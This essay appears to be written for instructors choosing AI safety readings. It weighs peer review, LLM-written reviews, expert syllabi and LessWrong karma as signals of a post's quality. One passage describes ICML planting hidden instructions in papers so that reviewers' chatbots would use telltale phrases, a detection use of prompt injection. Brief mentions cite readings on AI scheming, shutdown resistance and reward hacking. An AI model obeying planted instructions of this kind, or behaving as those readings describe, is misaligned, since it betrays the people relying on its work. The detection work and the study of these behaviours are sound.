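Cortes and Lawrence wanted to know where the inconsistency comes from. They treated each reviewer's score for a paper as a sum of three parts:

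score = *f* + *b* + *e*

Here *f* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and *e* is the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. The chairs could correct for *b*. About half of the remaining variance, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), was shared judgement, and the rest was individual opinion.

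They then simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and this mixture of shared and individual judgement. A little over 60 percent of the accepted papers would have been accepted again in a second round, compared with the roughly 50 percent they had observed. With so few accepted papers, the difference could be due to chance. Adding reviewers improved consistency, but each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

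Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part, *f*, objective quality, but it would also include any fashion or prejudice that reviewers share. The two also note that if two committees accepted papers for having long reference lists, they would agree perfectly and be wrong. If there must be errors, Cortes and Lawrence prefer inconsistent ones, because then no particular kind of paper loses out every time. Similarly, if LessWrong voters share a worldview, they might agree with one another more than NeurIPS reviewers do and still be worse judges of a post that challenges that worldview.

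Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the scores predicted the papers' citation counts seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, many of which had been published elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

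They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Some of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Citations are also a crude measure of quality, as the two chairs acknowledge, and they measure a paper's usefulness to researchers rather than to students. Still, the chairs' conclusion suggests that an instructor should treat acceptance as some protection against bad work, but can learn little more from a high score among accepted papers.

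Reviewers also recorded how confident they were in their assessments. For accepted papers, this confidence predicted citations better than the quality score did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use. If so, the confidence scores were an unintended measure of clarity, which may make them useful to teachers.

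### Conferences under strain in 2026

Both experiments took place before reviewers had modern chatbots, and conferences have kept growing. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026 (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). At three reviews a paper, that is about four per reviewer, the same as most NeurIPS reviewers had in 2014, so the individual workload may not have grown much. It is harder to find 17,000 qualified people and match them with the right papers all at once.

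The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave up its single yearly deadline in October and now takes papers all year, partly so that editors can look for specialist reviewers. Its editors explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, assignments depend on who is available and "not necessarily expertise". An editor with a paper on an unusual question in alignment would have fewer people to choose from than one in reinforcement learning, which is a large, established field.

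Many reviewers now also use an LLM to do some or all of the work. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that LLMs wrote about 21 percent of the official reviews for ICLR 2026, a third major conference (*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026). Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate, but even half that share would be a lot.

ICML tried two policies on the use of LLMs in reviewing in 2026. One banned them, and the other let reviewers use them for limited help, such as understanding a paper or polishing the wording of a review. The organisers assigned some of the papers and reviewers to a policy at random. Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer.

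This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having a rule. If LLMs affect reviews at all, the effect of reviewers not using them would be much larger.

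ICML also tried to catch offenders by hiding instructions in the submitted papers that would make a chatbot use telltale phrases. This exposed hundreds of reviewers, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). Authors at ICML review one another's submissions, and the conference disqualified 497 papers connected with the violations (Choi, 2026, *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse*). NeurIPS used the same method on its 2026 reviewers. One of them, Sören Auer, found the hidden text, assumed that the paper's authors had planted it to get a good review, and at first rejected the paper. He realised his mistake when he saw the same thing in a second paper.

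A review's quality matters more than who wrote it, and the evidence on quality is mixed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of 8,015 ICLR submissions that had at least one of each. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher 82 percent of the time, and the average AI score does so 71 percent of the time. Among submissions with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrows to 80 versus 75 percent. AI reviews also tend to resemble one another, so three may provide little more information than one. However, the ranking test measures agreement with the conference's decisions, and the people who made those decisions had read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked machine-written.

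People who knew they were reading an AI review often liked it. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review without a score. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, in a survey with 5,834 responses. The AI had more trouble telling important problems from minor ones, and it misread some equations and tables.

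According to the Alignment Journal's review of such experiments, the AI reviews cost under $1 a paper. Of the reviewers, 46.6 percent said the AI had caught something that people would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent said it had missed something that people would have noticed. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their evaluation. The journal will let reviewers use whatever AI tools they like, and plans to show them a specialised AI report only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that it doesn't steer their first impressions.

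### What this means for an essay

Conceptual essays don't fit well at any of these conferences. In 2014, NeurIPS instructed reviewers to ask whether a submission was a complete piece of work "or merely a position paper". The figures above therefore come almost entirely from papers with experiments or proofs, and we can't infer from them how often two committees would disagree about a conceptual essay, such as one on whether advanced AI systems would seek power.

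Reviewers would probably disagree more often about alignment essays than about ordinary machine-learning papers. Cortes and Lawrence observe that reviewers judge some qualities, such as novelty, more subjectively than others, such as rigour. A reviewer can check a proof line by line or ask for a missing experiment. With an essay, much depends on whether the framing seems natural and the examples typical, and experts who disagree about AI risk will often disagree about that too. If individual opinion makes up half of a reviewer's score for an ordinary machine-learning paper, it could easily make up more for an essay. Editors who choose reviewers well might offset some of this, but the Alignment Journal has not yet shown that it can.

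An instructor therefore shouldn't count a lack of peer review against a conceptual post. Its author may have had nowhere suitable to send it, and a rejection would have been only weak evidence against it. A conference's acceptance also doesn't settle whether a paper's argument is sound. The reviews are often more useful than the decision. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers, so an instructor can see whether anyone questioned the central argument and how the author replied.

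AI reviews might help with posts that no referee will see. An instructor can get one cheaply, and it may well spot a contradiction or a misdescribed source. The AAAI results suggest that it would be less reliable at judging whether an objection matters, which is usually what people disagree about in a conceptual essay. The instructor needs someone who knows the field and has read the whole post to judge that. An expert who has assigned the post in their own course presumably qualifies.

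## The case for relying on an expert's own selection

If forum readers rarely check a post properly and journals will never review most posts, somebody who knows the subject has to read them and choose. An instructor with that knowledge can do it alone. Anyone else can use an expert's choices, which is easy because many experts publish their syllabi.

The case for relying on an expert's own selection starts from pessimism about collective review. In January 2023, Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris explained their pessimism in reply to Habryka's proposal to use the Annual Review for alignment posts. Their reasons are relevant to anyone deciding whose judgement of a post to trust, though they were not advising teachers.

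### Why Shah and Shlegeris expected little from reviews

Shah had often complained that much alignment work was conceptually confused or was "simply stating points rather than arguing for them", but he doubted that reviews would help. Reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix such problems, which he thought unlikely. He also expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing at all, and to skip the details. Shlegeris, who works on AI control at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that he felt the same way about reviewing Alignment Forum posts.

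Shah wasn't very confident about this. He said a lot would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what they got for it. He was mainly pessimistic about extending the existing Annual Review, because forum commenters didn't seem good at engaging with details and often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper.

He wanted reviews to go into detail because readers can better decide how far to trust a piece of work when someone else has pointed out where the evidence is weaker than it looks. Reviews of the big picture were much less useful to him, since he already knew the arguments and guessed that he had spent about six months debating them.

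Students haven't heard those arguments, so this part of Shah's objection matters less in a classroom. A review that repeats a well-known disagreement about whether a research programme makes sense may be very useful to a beginner, even though it may bore Shah. But the instructor can't learn from it whether the post's argument works.

Shah gave plenty of detailed feedback, but much of it was private. The research he was more optimistic about usually came out as papers, and he sent his comments to the authors. He thought publishing them would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. He had also posted several technical reviews as forum comments in the previous six months, but he guessed they were of little use to anyone but the authors. So experts may have sent an author serious objections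 that never appeared under the post.

### What the replies change

Joe Collman thought Shah was asking too much of reviewers. He argued that they don't need to make fewer mistakes than the author, as long as they make different ones. Suppose a draft has 20 errors and its author finds 18. A reviewer who would find only 10 of the 20 is a weaker judge, but if the two overlook different things, the reviewer should still find about one of the two remaining errors. If both learned the subject from the same essays, the reviewer may well miss those two as well.

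Collman accepted that a reviewer can be so poor that the good objections get lost among the bad ones. Shah agreed that he had overstated his point, but he still expected reviewers to miss the problems. Neither had data. If Collman is right, an instructor has a reason to look for a critic trained outside the author's circle, even one who knows less about alignment.

Raemon called the sceptics' position "self-defeatingly wrong". Shah and Shlegeris presumably believed that they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, at least on the points in question. In that case, people who could write good reviews already existed but were busy. Raemon wasn't sure that reviewing would be a good use of their time either. He also doubted that the complaint applied to the best-known work, since only one or two of the posts then leading the vote seemed to him to have the faults Shah described.

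Shah agreed that some posts didn't have them, but he thought that a review by "a randomly selected alignment person" would not be very useful for any of the leading posts. An editor or an instructor can choose a good reviewer instead of a random one, so Shah's argument is weaker against a well-run journal than against a forum vote. The journal's main problem is then the one Raemon identified, which is that good judges have little time. Putting a post on a reading list takes an expert much less time than reviewing it in public.

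### Shah's newsletter and Ngo's curriculum

Shah knew how much time this takes because he had been doing it since April 2018. His Alignment Newsletter began as a list of new papers for colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Most weeks it carried summaries of recent papers and posts, with opinions on them, and Shah kept everything in a public spreadsheet. After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, although he estimated that the field had no more than about 200 researchers.

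Shah thought he could decide fairly accurately in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter. Reading and summarising took much longer, and each issue took 15 to 20 hours. Five minutes may be enough for an expert to see that a post is relevant, but not to check a long argument. If an expert lists a post without comment, that is therefore only weak evidence that the post is correct. A summary with an opinion is better evidence, because the expert had to understand the argument to write it.

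He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. People write about ideas they think are important, so they tend to describe them too favourably, and a researcher who wasn't involved can correct for this. But he had decided at the start not to criticise any work strongly in the newsletter, and argued his stronger disagreements elsewhere. If he didn't mention a serious problem, readers couldn't assume he had found none.

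The newsletter also had gaps. Shah often left out good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, because he found it hard to understand. He also worried a little that, because nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, they might all come to believe something it had included, then become too sure of it because everyone else believed it too. He thought this unlikely, since each issue covered so much. But he got very little feedback that could have corrected him. Apart from one colleague's comments, he got a comment on the content about once every three or four weeks.

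By January 2023 the newsletter had lapsed, and an attempt to revive it in 2022 had not lasted. When someone suggested that a part-time employee could take it over, another commenter replied that summarising research well takes very rare skills. If a good selection depends on one person with such skills, it can stop when that person gets busy.

Richard Ngo, who had written some of the newsletter's summaries, compiled and maintained readings for beginners in the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can act competently across a broad range of tasks. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021), participants read for eight weeks and then did a project. They met weekly in groups of four to six with a discussion leader. The first half of the curriculum covered reasons for worrying about AGI, and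 the second covered proposed technical solutions. Ngo asked readers to suggest additions but chose the readings himself.

The curriculum became the basis of a course at BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety online. Reynolds (2023) writes in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that BlueDot grew out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge that had worked with Ngo. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so the choices Ngo made for a few discussion groups have probably influenced what thousands of newcomers read.

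### What current courses assign

Four recent courses give some idea of how often instructors choose forum posts. Peter Henderson taught *COS 598A* (2025), a graduate seminar on AI safety at Princeton, and Boaz Barak taught *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course at Harvard. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course for people with a technical background.

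| Course | Readings counted | Forum posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University, spring 2025 | about 120 | about 4 | 3% |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| UC Berkeley, spring 2026 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| BlueDot, core readings from units 2 to 5 | 27 | at least 1 | at least 4% |

Most of the other readings are papers, and the rest include company reports, blog posts and introductory explainers. The BlueDot figure is a minimum because its lists give titles but not where each piece appeared. The post included in that figure is in BlueDot's *Unit 3* and is about whether AI models that resist being shut down are protecting themselves or have misread their instructions.

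Most of Princeton's forum posts are about interpretability methods. One of these, also on the Berkeley list, covers causal scrubbing, a way of testing a hypothesis about what a neural network is computing. Shah wrote Princeton's one conceptual post, in which he argues that people often confuse themselves when they sort AI failures into "outer" misalignment (the developers specified the wrong goal) and "inner" misalignment (the system learned a different one).

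Berkeley's two conceptual posts discuss what interpretability research should try to achieve. Both are by Neel Nanda, who leads such research at Google DeepMind. The group spent a whole session on them in February 2026. Nanda had published them in 2025, so they had not yet been through the Annual Review, and whoever chose them could not use its results.

The three universities list about 175 readings, of which three are conceptual forum posts, all by researchers at Google DeepMind. Three posts are too few to prove anything, but they are consistent with instructors mostly trusting a post when they already know its author's research.

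The low count doesn't show that these instructors insist on peer review. Barak's list includes a Medium article and Lilian Weng's blog post on reward hacking. Conceptual work also appears on these lists as papers. Princeton and Berkeley both include *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 preprint about AI systems that develop goals of their own, and Harvard includes Joe Carlsmith's long report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later. An instructor who likes a forum post should check whether its author has also written it up as a paper.

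Subject matter probably explains some of the difference too. Barak asked LessWrong users for advice before his course, and one recommended an overview of agent foundations. He replied that he planned to keep the course "very empirical", and a course like that needs few conceptual posts, however good they are.

Instructors seldom explain how they choose readings. Stanford (2024) told students that its AI safety course "builds mainly on technical AI research papers". In *About This Course* (2024), Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto explained that he wanted "NeurIPS-like research papers where possible", because many of the field's basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. When nobody had presented a topic in a way that AI researchers could easily follow, he lectured on it himself. Lecturing lets an expert teach a good idea without assigning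 the confusing post it came from, but it requires an instructor who knows the subject.

Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, which one of its researchers made for a 2026 fellowship, has the clearest criterion. The researcher chose readings that describe ideas "regularly used by me and my coworkers", and warned that the selection reflected "my opinionated views of the field". Shlegeris was among those who gave advice on it. At least eight of the entries are LessWrong posts, and one of these entries also directs readers to the post's top comment. Forum posts are much more common here than on the university lists, which is unsurprising because the subject is conceptual and the researcher works among people who write for the forums.

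### What it means to be on a list

An expert may assign a post without agreeing with it. The Redwood researcher suggested that readers consider whether they agreed with each piece and how its predictions had held up. BlueDot's optional readings in *Unit 4* include two forum posts that argue against common hopes for interpretability, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. The first was a core reading in *Unit 6* of an earlier BlueDot course, alongside a long list of theories of impact for interpretability. An instructor who assigned only the critique would leave out the list that BlueDot chose to go with it.

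Some lists are also much more selective than others. Princeton's students held two debates a week, each about one or two papers, or roughly 20 debates in the term. Most of the 120 suggestions never came up for debate, whereas the Berkeley group planned to discuss nearly all of its 20 readings. A place on the Berkeley list is therefore stronger evidence that somebody thought the piece deserved class time.

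The Princeton debates also got students to produce the kind of detailed review that Shah found lacking on the forums. Two students criticised the paper and two defended it, while the rest of the class scored it before and after the debate. The critics had to be specific, for example by saying which experiments were missing if they found the existing ones unconvincing. The same format would suit a conceptual post, with critics naming the step in the argument that fails. But if the students all miss the same error, someone who knows the subject has to point it out.

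### One person's taste

The replies to Barak's request for advice show how much a selection depends on who is asked. A Redwood employee recommended spending a reasonably large part of the course on scheming, which Redwood studies, and admitted to being biased. An applicant to the class suggested ten papers, four of them from "my own niche research interests". Others wanted more on AI takeoff, law or the hardest obstacles to alignment. These suggestions are all reasonable, but no course could follow every one.

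Barak may have a bias of his own, because he also works at OpenAI, as he disclosed on the course page. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025), he wrote that it was easier for him to get speakers from OpenAI and that he knew topics such as its model specification more deeply. Of the ten guest lecturers named on his schedule, four were from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google DeepMind, Redwood and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The schedule tilts noticeably towards OpenAI, but students still heard from its competitors.

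Experts also tend to assign their own work. BlueDot's *Unit 1*, from a 2023 successor to Ngo's curriculum, included two pieces by Ngo. These may well have been the best introductions available, but Ngo was not a neutral judge of them, so an instructor should look for someone else who recommends them.

A disclosed bias is easier to deal with than a hidden one. The Redwood list is a good guide to what people at Redwood think about, and an instructor can balance it with readings chosen by someone who finds scheming unlikely. Karma also reflects the tastes of the people who vote, but an instructor can't ask a crowd of voters what they were looking for.

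### When several syllabi are really one

A post that appears on five syllabi may be a less safe choice than it looks, because one person may have chosen it and the others copied. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, describes its reading list, *Alignment Fellowship F25* (2025), as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, which goes back to Ngo's. A post on all three lists may therefore reflect a single decision that Ngo made years ago.

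Other groups don't mention where their material came from. AI Safety UCI (2026), at the University of California, Irvine, introduces its programme in almost the same words as BAIST (2024), the group at Brown University, though the two could still have chosen different readings. The policy syllabus of AISST, a student group at Harvard, provides better evidence of copying. It assigns pages 2, 6 to 7 and "bottom of page 8-11" of one long paper, and another student group's syllabus has exactly the same instruction, which two people are unlikely to have written independently.

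Copying is often sensible. A student group with no expert is probably better off with BlueDot's readings than with whatever its members happened to like, and TAISI was open about what it did. But copies add no evidence, and they can preserve a choice that its author was unsure about. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, designed a reading list on AI safety strategy for people who had already taken BlueDot's alignment course. Its organisers wrote that they were "not confident" it was the best possible version, a warning that someone who copies the list may leave out.

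Identical page ranges, time estimates and ordering in two reading lists suggest a common source, whereas different comments on the same post suggest that two people read it. The Berkeley list has a sentence or two about most of its readings, which helps with this comparison and also lets newcomers see what to expect. It describes Nanda's two posts as "agenda-setting essays", so students know they are reading a position rather than a set of results.

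### An instructor who is new to the field

Although the people who most need an expert's selection are the least able to tell who is an expert, they can check a person's record more easily than an argument. A newcomer can find out whether someone has published research on the subject, taught it before, or persuaded researchers from several organisations to speak to their class.

Competent people will still disagree. Shah said that people can plausibly all accept a piece of alignment work as progress only if they belong to the same school of thought. A newcomer who follows one expert may therefore teach one school's view as the whole field's without noticing. Using two lists from people who disagree reduces this risk and takes fairly little extra work. A post on both lists is probably important to the debate. If the lists don't overlap, the instructor can take a reading from each and tell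 students why the two experts chose differently.

Lists also go out of date. The Redwood researcher marked one report as "somewhat obsoleted" by newer work and warned that a newer list had largely replaced the readings in another section. Most syllabi have no such notes, so a newcomer who finds a good list from 2023 can't easily tell which posts its creator would still assign.

The most serious difficulty is that experts choose readings for classes that they or other experts will lead. An AI safety expert leads every BlueDot discussion, and Grosse promised his students tips for interpreting work that wasn't written as research papers. An expert can safely assign a post with a bad section because they can explain in class what is wrong with it, but a newcomer who takes the post from the reading list won't get that explanation.

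The newcomer can ask for it, though. Many instructors list an email address on their course page, and a private answer takes much less work than a public review. The newcomer could ask someone who has taught the post which claim students tend to accept too easily and what that person would assign alongside the post.

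## What karma and curation measure: quality, popularity or agreement

An instructor with no expert to ask can still look at a post's karma. Karma could reflect how good the post is, how many people saw it, or how well it fits what LessWrong readers already believe, and the total alone isn't enough to tell these apart. Researchers and forum users have tested some of these possibilities, mostly with small samples.

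### How well karma matches later opinion

The simplest test is to compare a post's karma with what readers thought of it when they looked back. After the first Annual Review, which covered posts from 2018, LessWrong published both figures for each post, and a user calculated a correlation of 0.355, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Excluding one post that voters had marked down heavily because of its author raises the correlation to 0.425.

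Another user thought the scatter plot showed a relationship that held up to about 150 karma and then blurred. Somebody else thought it held throughout, except for three outliers at the top. The ranking had only 74 posts, so either reading could be right. If the first is right, an instructor choosing between posts with 160 and 300 karma learns very little from the difference.

The EA Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong and held a Decade Review, in which users could score old posts from −9 to +9. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the top 150 posts in that Review with the top 371 by karma, after adjusting for the forum's growth. The two rankings correlated at 0.47, which he called "a passing grade".

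That figure is less reliable than it looks. Over half of the 150 posts weren't among the 371, so Young didn't know their karma rank and gave them all an invented rank of 1,000. A different value would have changed the correlation. The number of missing posts doesn't depend on this choice and is more useful to a teacher. Someone who had read all 371 of the most upvoted posts would still have missed most of the ones that users later valued highest.

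A third comparison covered eight posts that had won an EA Forum prize, using another user's estimates of how much good each had done. The correlation with karma was 0.4, but with so few posts, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30 percent of the time even if karma and impact were unrelated. Because all eight posts were prize winners, the comparison also can't show whether karma separates good posts from bad ones.

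More recently, as part of a project to map the EA Forum, Brooks had language models grade posts for quality and controversy. The quality grades correlated more with karma, and the controversy grades more with the number of comments. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that karma measures more than how much argument a post caused. But the models may give high grades to the same fluent prose that people upvote, and Brooks expected their grades to be a worse measure of quality than karma.

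### What a correlation of 0.355 means for a choice between two posts

An instructor usually wants to know which of two posts is better. If karma and later votes both follow a roughly normal distribution with correlation *r*, the chance that the post with more karma also gets more votes in the Review is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

To see why, take two posts at random. Let *x* be the difference in their karma and *y* the difference in their Review votes, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then *y* = *rx* + √(1 − *r*²) *z*, where *z* is random noise independent of karma. The point (*x*, *z*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first post has more karma (*x* > 0) over half the circle, an angle of π. Within that half, it also has more Review votes (*y* > 0) over an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula.

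| Comparison | Correlation | Chance that the higher-karma post also wins later |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Review | 0.355 | 62% |
| 2018 Review without the post marked down for its author | 0.425 | 64% |
| EA Forum Decade Review | 0.47 | 66% |
| Impact estimates for eight posts | 0.40 | 63% |

Tossing a coin would give 50 percent, so karma helps, but it picks the wrong post more than a third of the time.

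These are averages over all pairs, and a wide gap in karma is more informative than a narrow one. If two posts are *d* standard deviations apart in karma, the chance is Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *r* = 0.355, the chance is 55 percent for a gap of half a standard deviation and 70 percent for a gap of two.

Real karma isn't normally distributed, because a few posts have enormous scores. Only the order of the posts matters for the first formula, so it still works if some rescaling, such as taking logarithms, makes both sets of scores roughly normal. *r* would then have to be calculated from the rescaled scores. The EA Forum figure is the roughest, because so many of Young's posts share a rank.

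The true relationship could be stronger than these numbers suggest, because the 2018 comparison includes only nominated posts, which are a small and unusual group. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and that 196, about 4 percent of all the posts, reached the final. Posts that hardly anyone liked never get that far, and karma may be quite good at separating those from the rest.

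The relationship between karma and quality could also be weaker than the correlation suggests. Only users with 1,000 karma or more could vote in the first Review, and their votes also count most towards karma. If they liked a post in 2018 for a bad reason, they may well have liked it a year later for the same reason. They were also more likely to have read the high-karma posts, which the site had shown to more people, and voters tend to vote for what they have read. Part of the correlation therefore measures how consistent one group's tastes are.

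Peer review isn't obviously better by this kind of test, because reviewers' scores at NeurIPS 2014 barely predicted how often other researchers cited the accepted papers. But those researchers mostly hadn't seen the scores, whereas people voting in the Annual Review could see a post's karma. An instructor can't learn from either comparison whether a post's argument is correct.

### Herding

If karma depended only on quality, the same content would do about equally well every time. LessWrong began in 2008 as a copy of Reddit's code, according to *Improving on the Karma System*, a proposal to replace karma with star ratings. Researchers have studied Reddit's votes in much more detail than LessWrong's, and *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reviews this research. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec studied pictures that people had posted more than once and found that a later copy could become more popular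 than the original. They still concluded that good content largely "speaks for itself". Stoddard used voting patterns to estimate the underlying quality of posts. His estimates correlated with the final scores, but some posts of similar quality ended up with quite different scores.

Herding is one possible reason for such differences. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, *Science*, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on herding at a social news site. The researchers raised or lowered the starting scores of some comments, chosen at random, and left others alone. Without randomisation, further upvotes on a popular comment would not be evidence of herding, because the comment may simply be good.

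Raising the starting score made users 32 percent more likely to give a positive rating and increased final scores by 25 percent on average. Lowering it had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users joined in with the negative rating while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The experimenters found little sign that a higher score just attracted more generous voters, and concluded that seeing the score had changed some people's opinions.

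A 25 percent boost would lift a post from 80 karma to 100, which is too little to make a bad post famous but enough that an instructor should ignore differences of that size. The effect might be larger on LessWrong, where a single strong vote can add up to 16 points before most people have seen the post. It might also be smaller, because readers who have spent 40 minutes on an essay have more basis for their own judgment than people glancing at a comment. Muchnik and colleagues found that herding varied with the topic and with whether people were rating friends or enemies, so their average may not apply to alignment posts.

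The only experiment on LessWrong itself, *LW anchoring experiment* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is much smaller. It started in 2012, when another user noticed that many top posts had a first comment beginning with "upvoted". Gwern set up a second account. After publishing a post, he and a few volunteers tossed a coin and used that account to leave a comment starting with either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "not very interesting". They didn't actually vote. Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later.

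The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. Much of the gap comes from one post with 120 karma. Without it, the first average falls to 33. A test that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution gave a p-value of 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it, neither of which is significant by the usual standards. Gwern also ran a regression that gave much lower p-values, but it assumes that points arrive independently at a steady rate, and the scores were much too spread out to fit that assumption.

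Gwern thought the data still favoured a real effect, because a study of 17 posts would detect only an implausibly large one. That is reasonable, since the larger experiment points the same way, but the data can't show how big the effect is. He also doubted that about ten points would matter to anyone. They could matter to an instructor who assigns only posts above a strict cut-off, such as 50 karma, which is a good reason not to use one.

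### Who gets to see a post

LessWrong shows popular posts to more people, which gives those posts more chances to collect votes. The front page has traditionally ranked posts by a formula borrowed from the technology site Hacker News, in which karma moves a post up and age moves it down. Suppose two equally good posts appear on the same afternoon, and one gets a strong upvote in its first hour. That post will stay near the top for longer, more people will read it, and some of them will upvote it. The karma gap can keep growing even if every voter ignores the score and judges the post on its merits.

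According to one commenter, a post's title and opening paragraphs largely determine how much attention it gets at first. The commenter thought that good posts with unpromising openings can still find readers, but more slowly and by word of mouth.

LessWrong's default settings also put alignment posts at a disadvantage. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* explains that the site boosts posts about rationality and "world modeling" by default. The team introduced the boost when AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else. An alignment post with 80 karma may therefore have had a smaller audience than an essay on decision-making with the same score, so comparing the two scores is unfair to the alignment post.

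For logged-in users, half of the default list now comes from a recommendation engine, which learns from what people click on, read to the end and vote for. In its first trial, people clicked 20 to 30 percent more often, but the team found that the engine did this by showing them the most clickbait-like posts. The developers fixed much of the problem by making the engine rotate its suggestions and requiring that half of them be over a year old.

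LessWrong's developers had hoped that votes would help their recommendation engine tell good posts from clickbait, but they found that people voted on clickbait at least as often as on good posts. This is worrying for anyone who relies on karma. The developers reported that voting is rare overall and "not a signal that cuts through clickbait-y-ness". People also vote much less on older posts, though the developers weren't sure that this meant readers valued them less. These findings didn't come from a designed study, and the announcement gives no figures, but the developers run the site and had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

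Curation brings another burst of attention, because LessWrong gives the three latest curated posts their own place on its home page and emails each one to about 30,000 subscribers. If 15,000 of them open the email and one in 500 of those gives a normal upvote, the post would gain 30 to 60 points, which is around or above an average post's whole score. The one-in-500 rate is only an illustration, but even a tiny response would make a curated post's score hard to compare with those of other posts.

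Exposure also changes over time. An old post can keep gaining karma for years if people link to it, and the site's readership has grown. Comparing posts from the same month removes some of this distortion. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of Reddit, similarly counts a post as highly upvoted if its score is in the top quarter for its community and month. It also treats scores as a sign of "approval by the community rather than a guarantee of accuracy or quality", which is a sensible way to treat karma too.

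### Topics and opinions that voters favour

Some posts appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, so two audiences score the same text. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Kniejski (2025) collected 189 of these posts from March to September 2025 and sorted them by topic. He used each post's EA Forum karma as a rough measure of its quality and estimated how much LessWrong karma posts on each topic get for a given amount of EA Forum karma.

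| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma predicted for 100 EA Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks and hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: practical matters, such as advice and hiring | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: facts and news | 32 | 81 |
| Comparing causes and maximising good | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

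By this estimate, a post about AI risk gets more than four times as much karma on LessWrong as one about biosecurity or animal welfare that EA Forum readers liked equally well. Kniejski warns that a few unusual posts strongly influence the results and that his model is very simple. It assumes, for example, that a post with no karma on one site will have none on the other. The last row is based on only 11 posts. Still, the differences are large, and one would expect them on a site whose readers care a lot about AI.

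Kniejski's data show that karma depends heavily on topic, so an instructor should compare a post only with others on the same subject. The data don't prove that voters reward agreement. Readers may upvote posts about AI risk more often because they find the subject interesting, and an essay arguing that the risk is small would probably fall in the same category as one arguing that it is large. Testing for agreement would require comparing equally good posts that reach opposite conclusions on the same question.

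The other evidence about agreement is mostly testimony. One frequent LessWrong author jokingly listed ways to get karma, including an ongoing dispute, a catchy title and support for beliefs the community already holds, such as that cities should build more housing. *Improving on the Karma System* complains that a post with a high score may just be "preaching to the choir". It also suggests that people like to side with the group's most popular members, though less confidently, because LessWrong has so many contrarians.

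One post's low score in the 2018 Review is hard to explain except as voters punishing it because of who wrote it, against the site's guidance. This is a single post, and the vote was in the Review, not for karma, but the same people cast both kinds of vote. Removing the post raised the correlation from 0.355 to 0.425.

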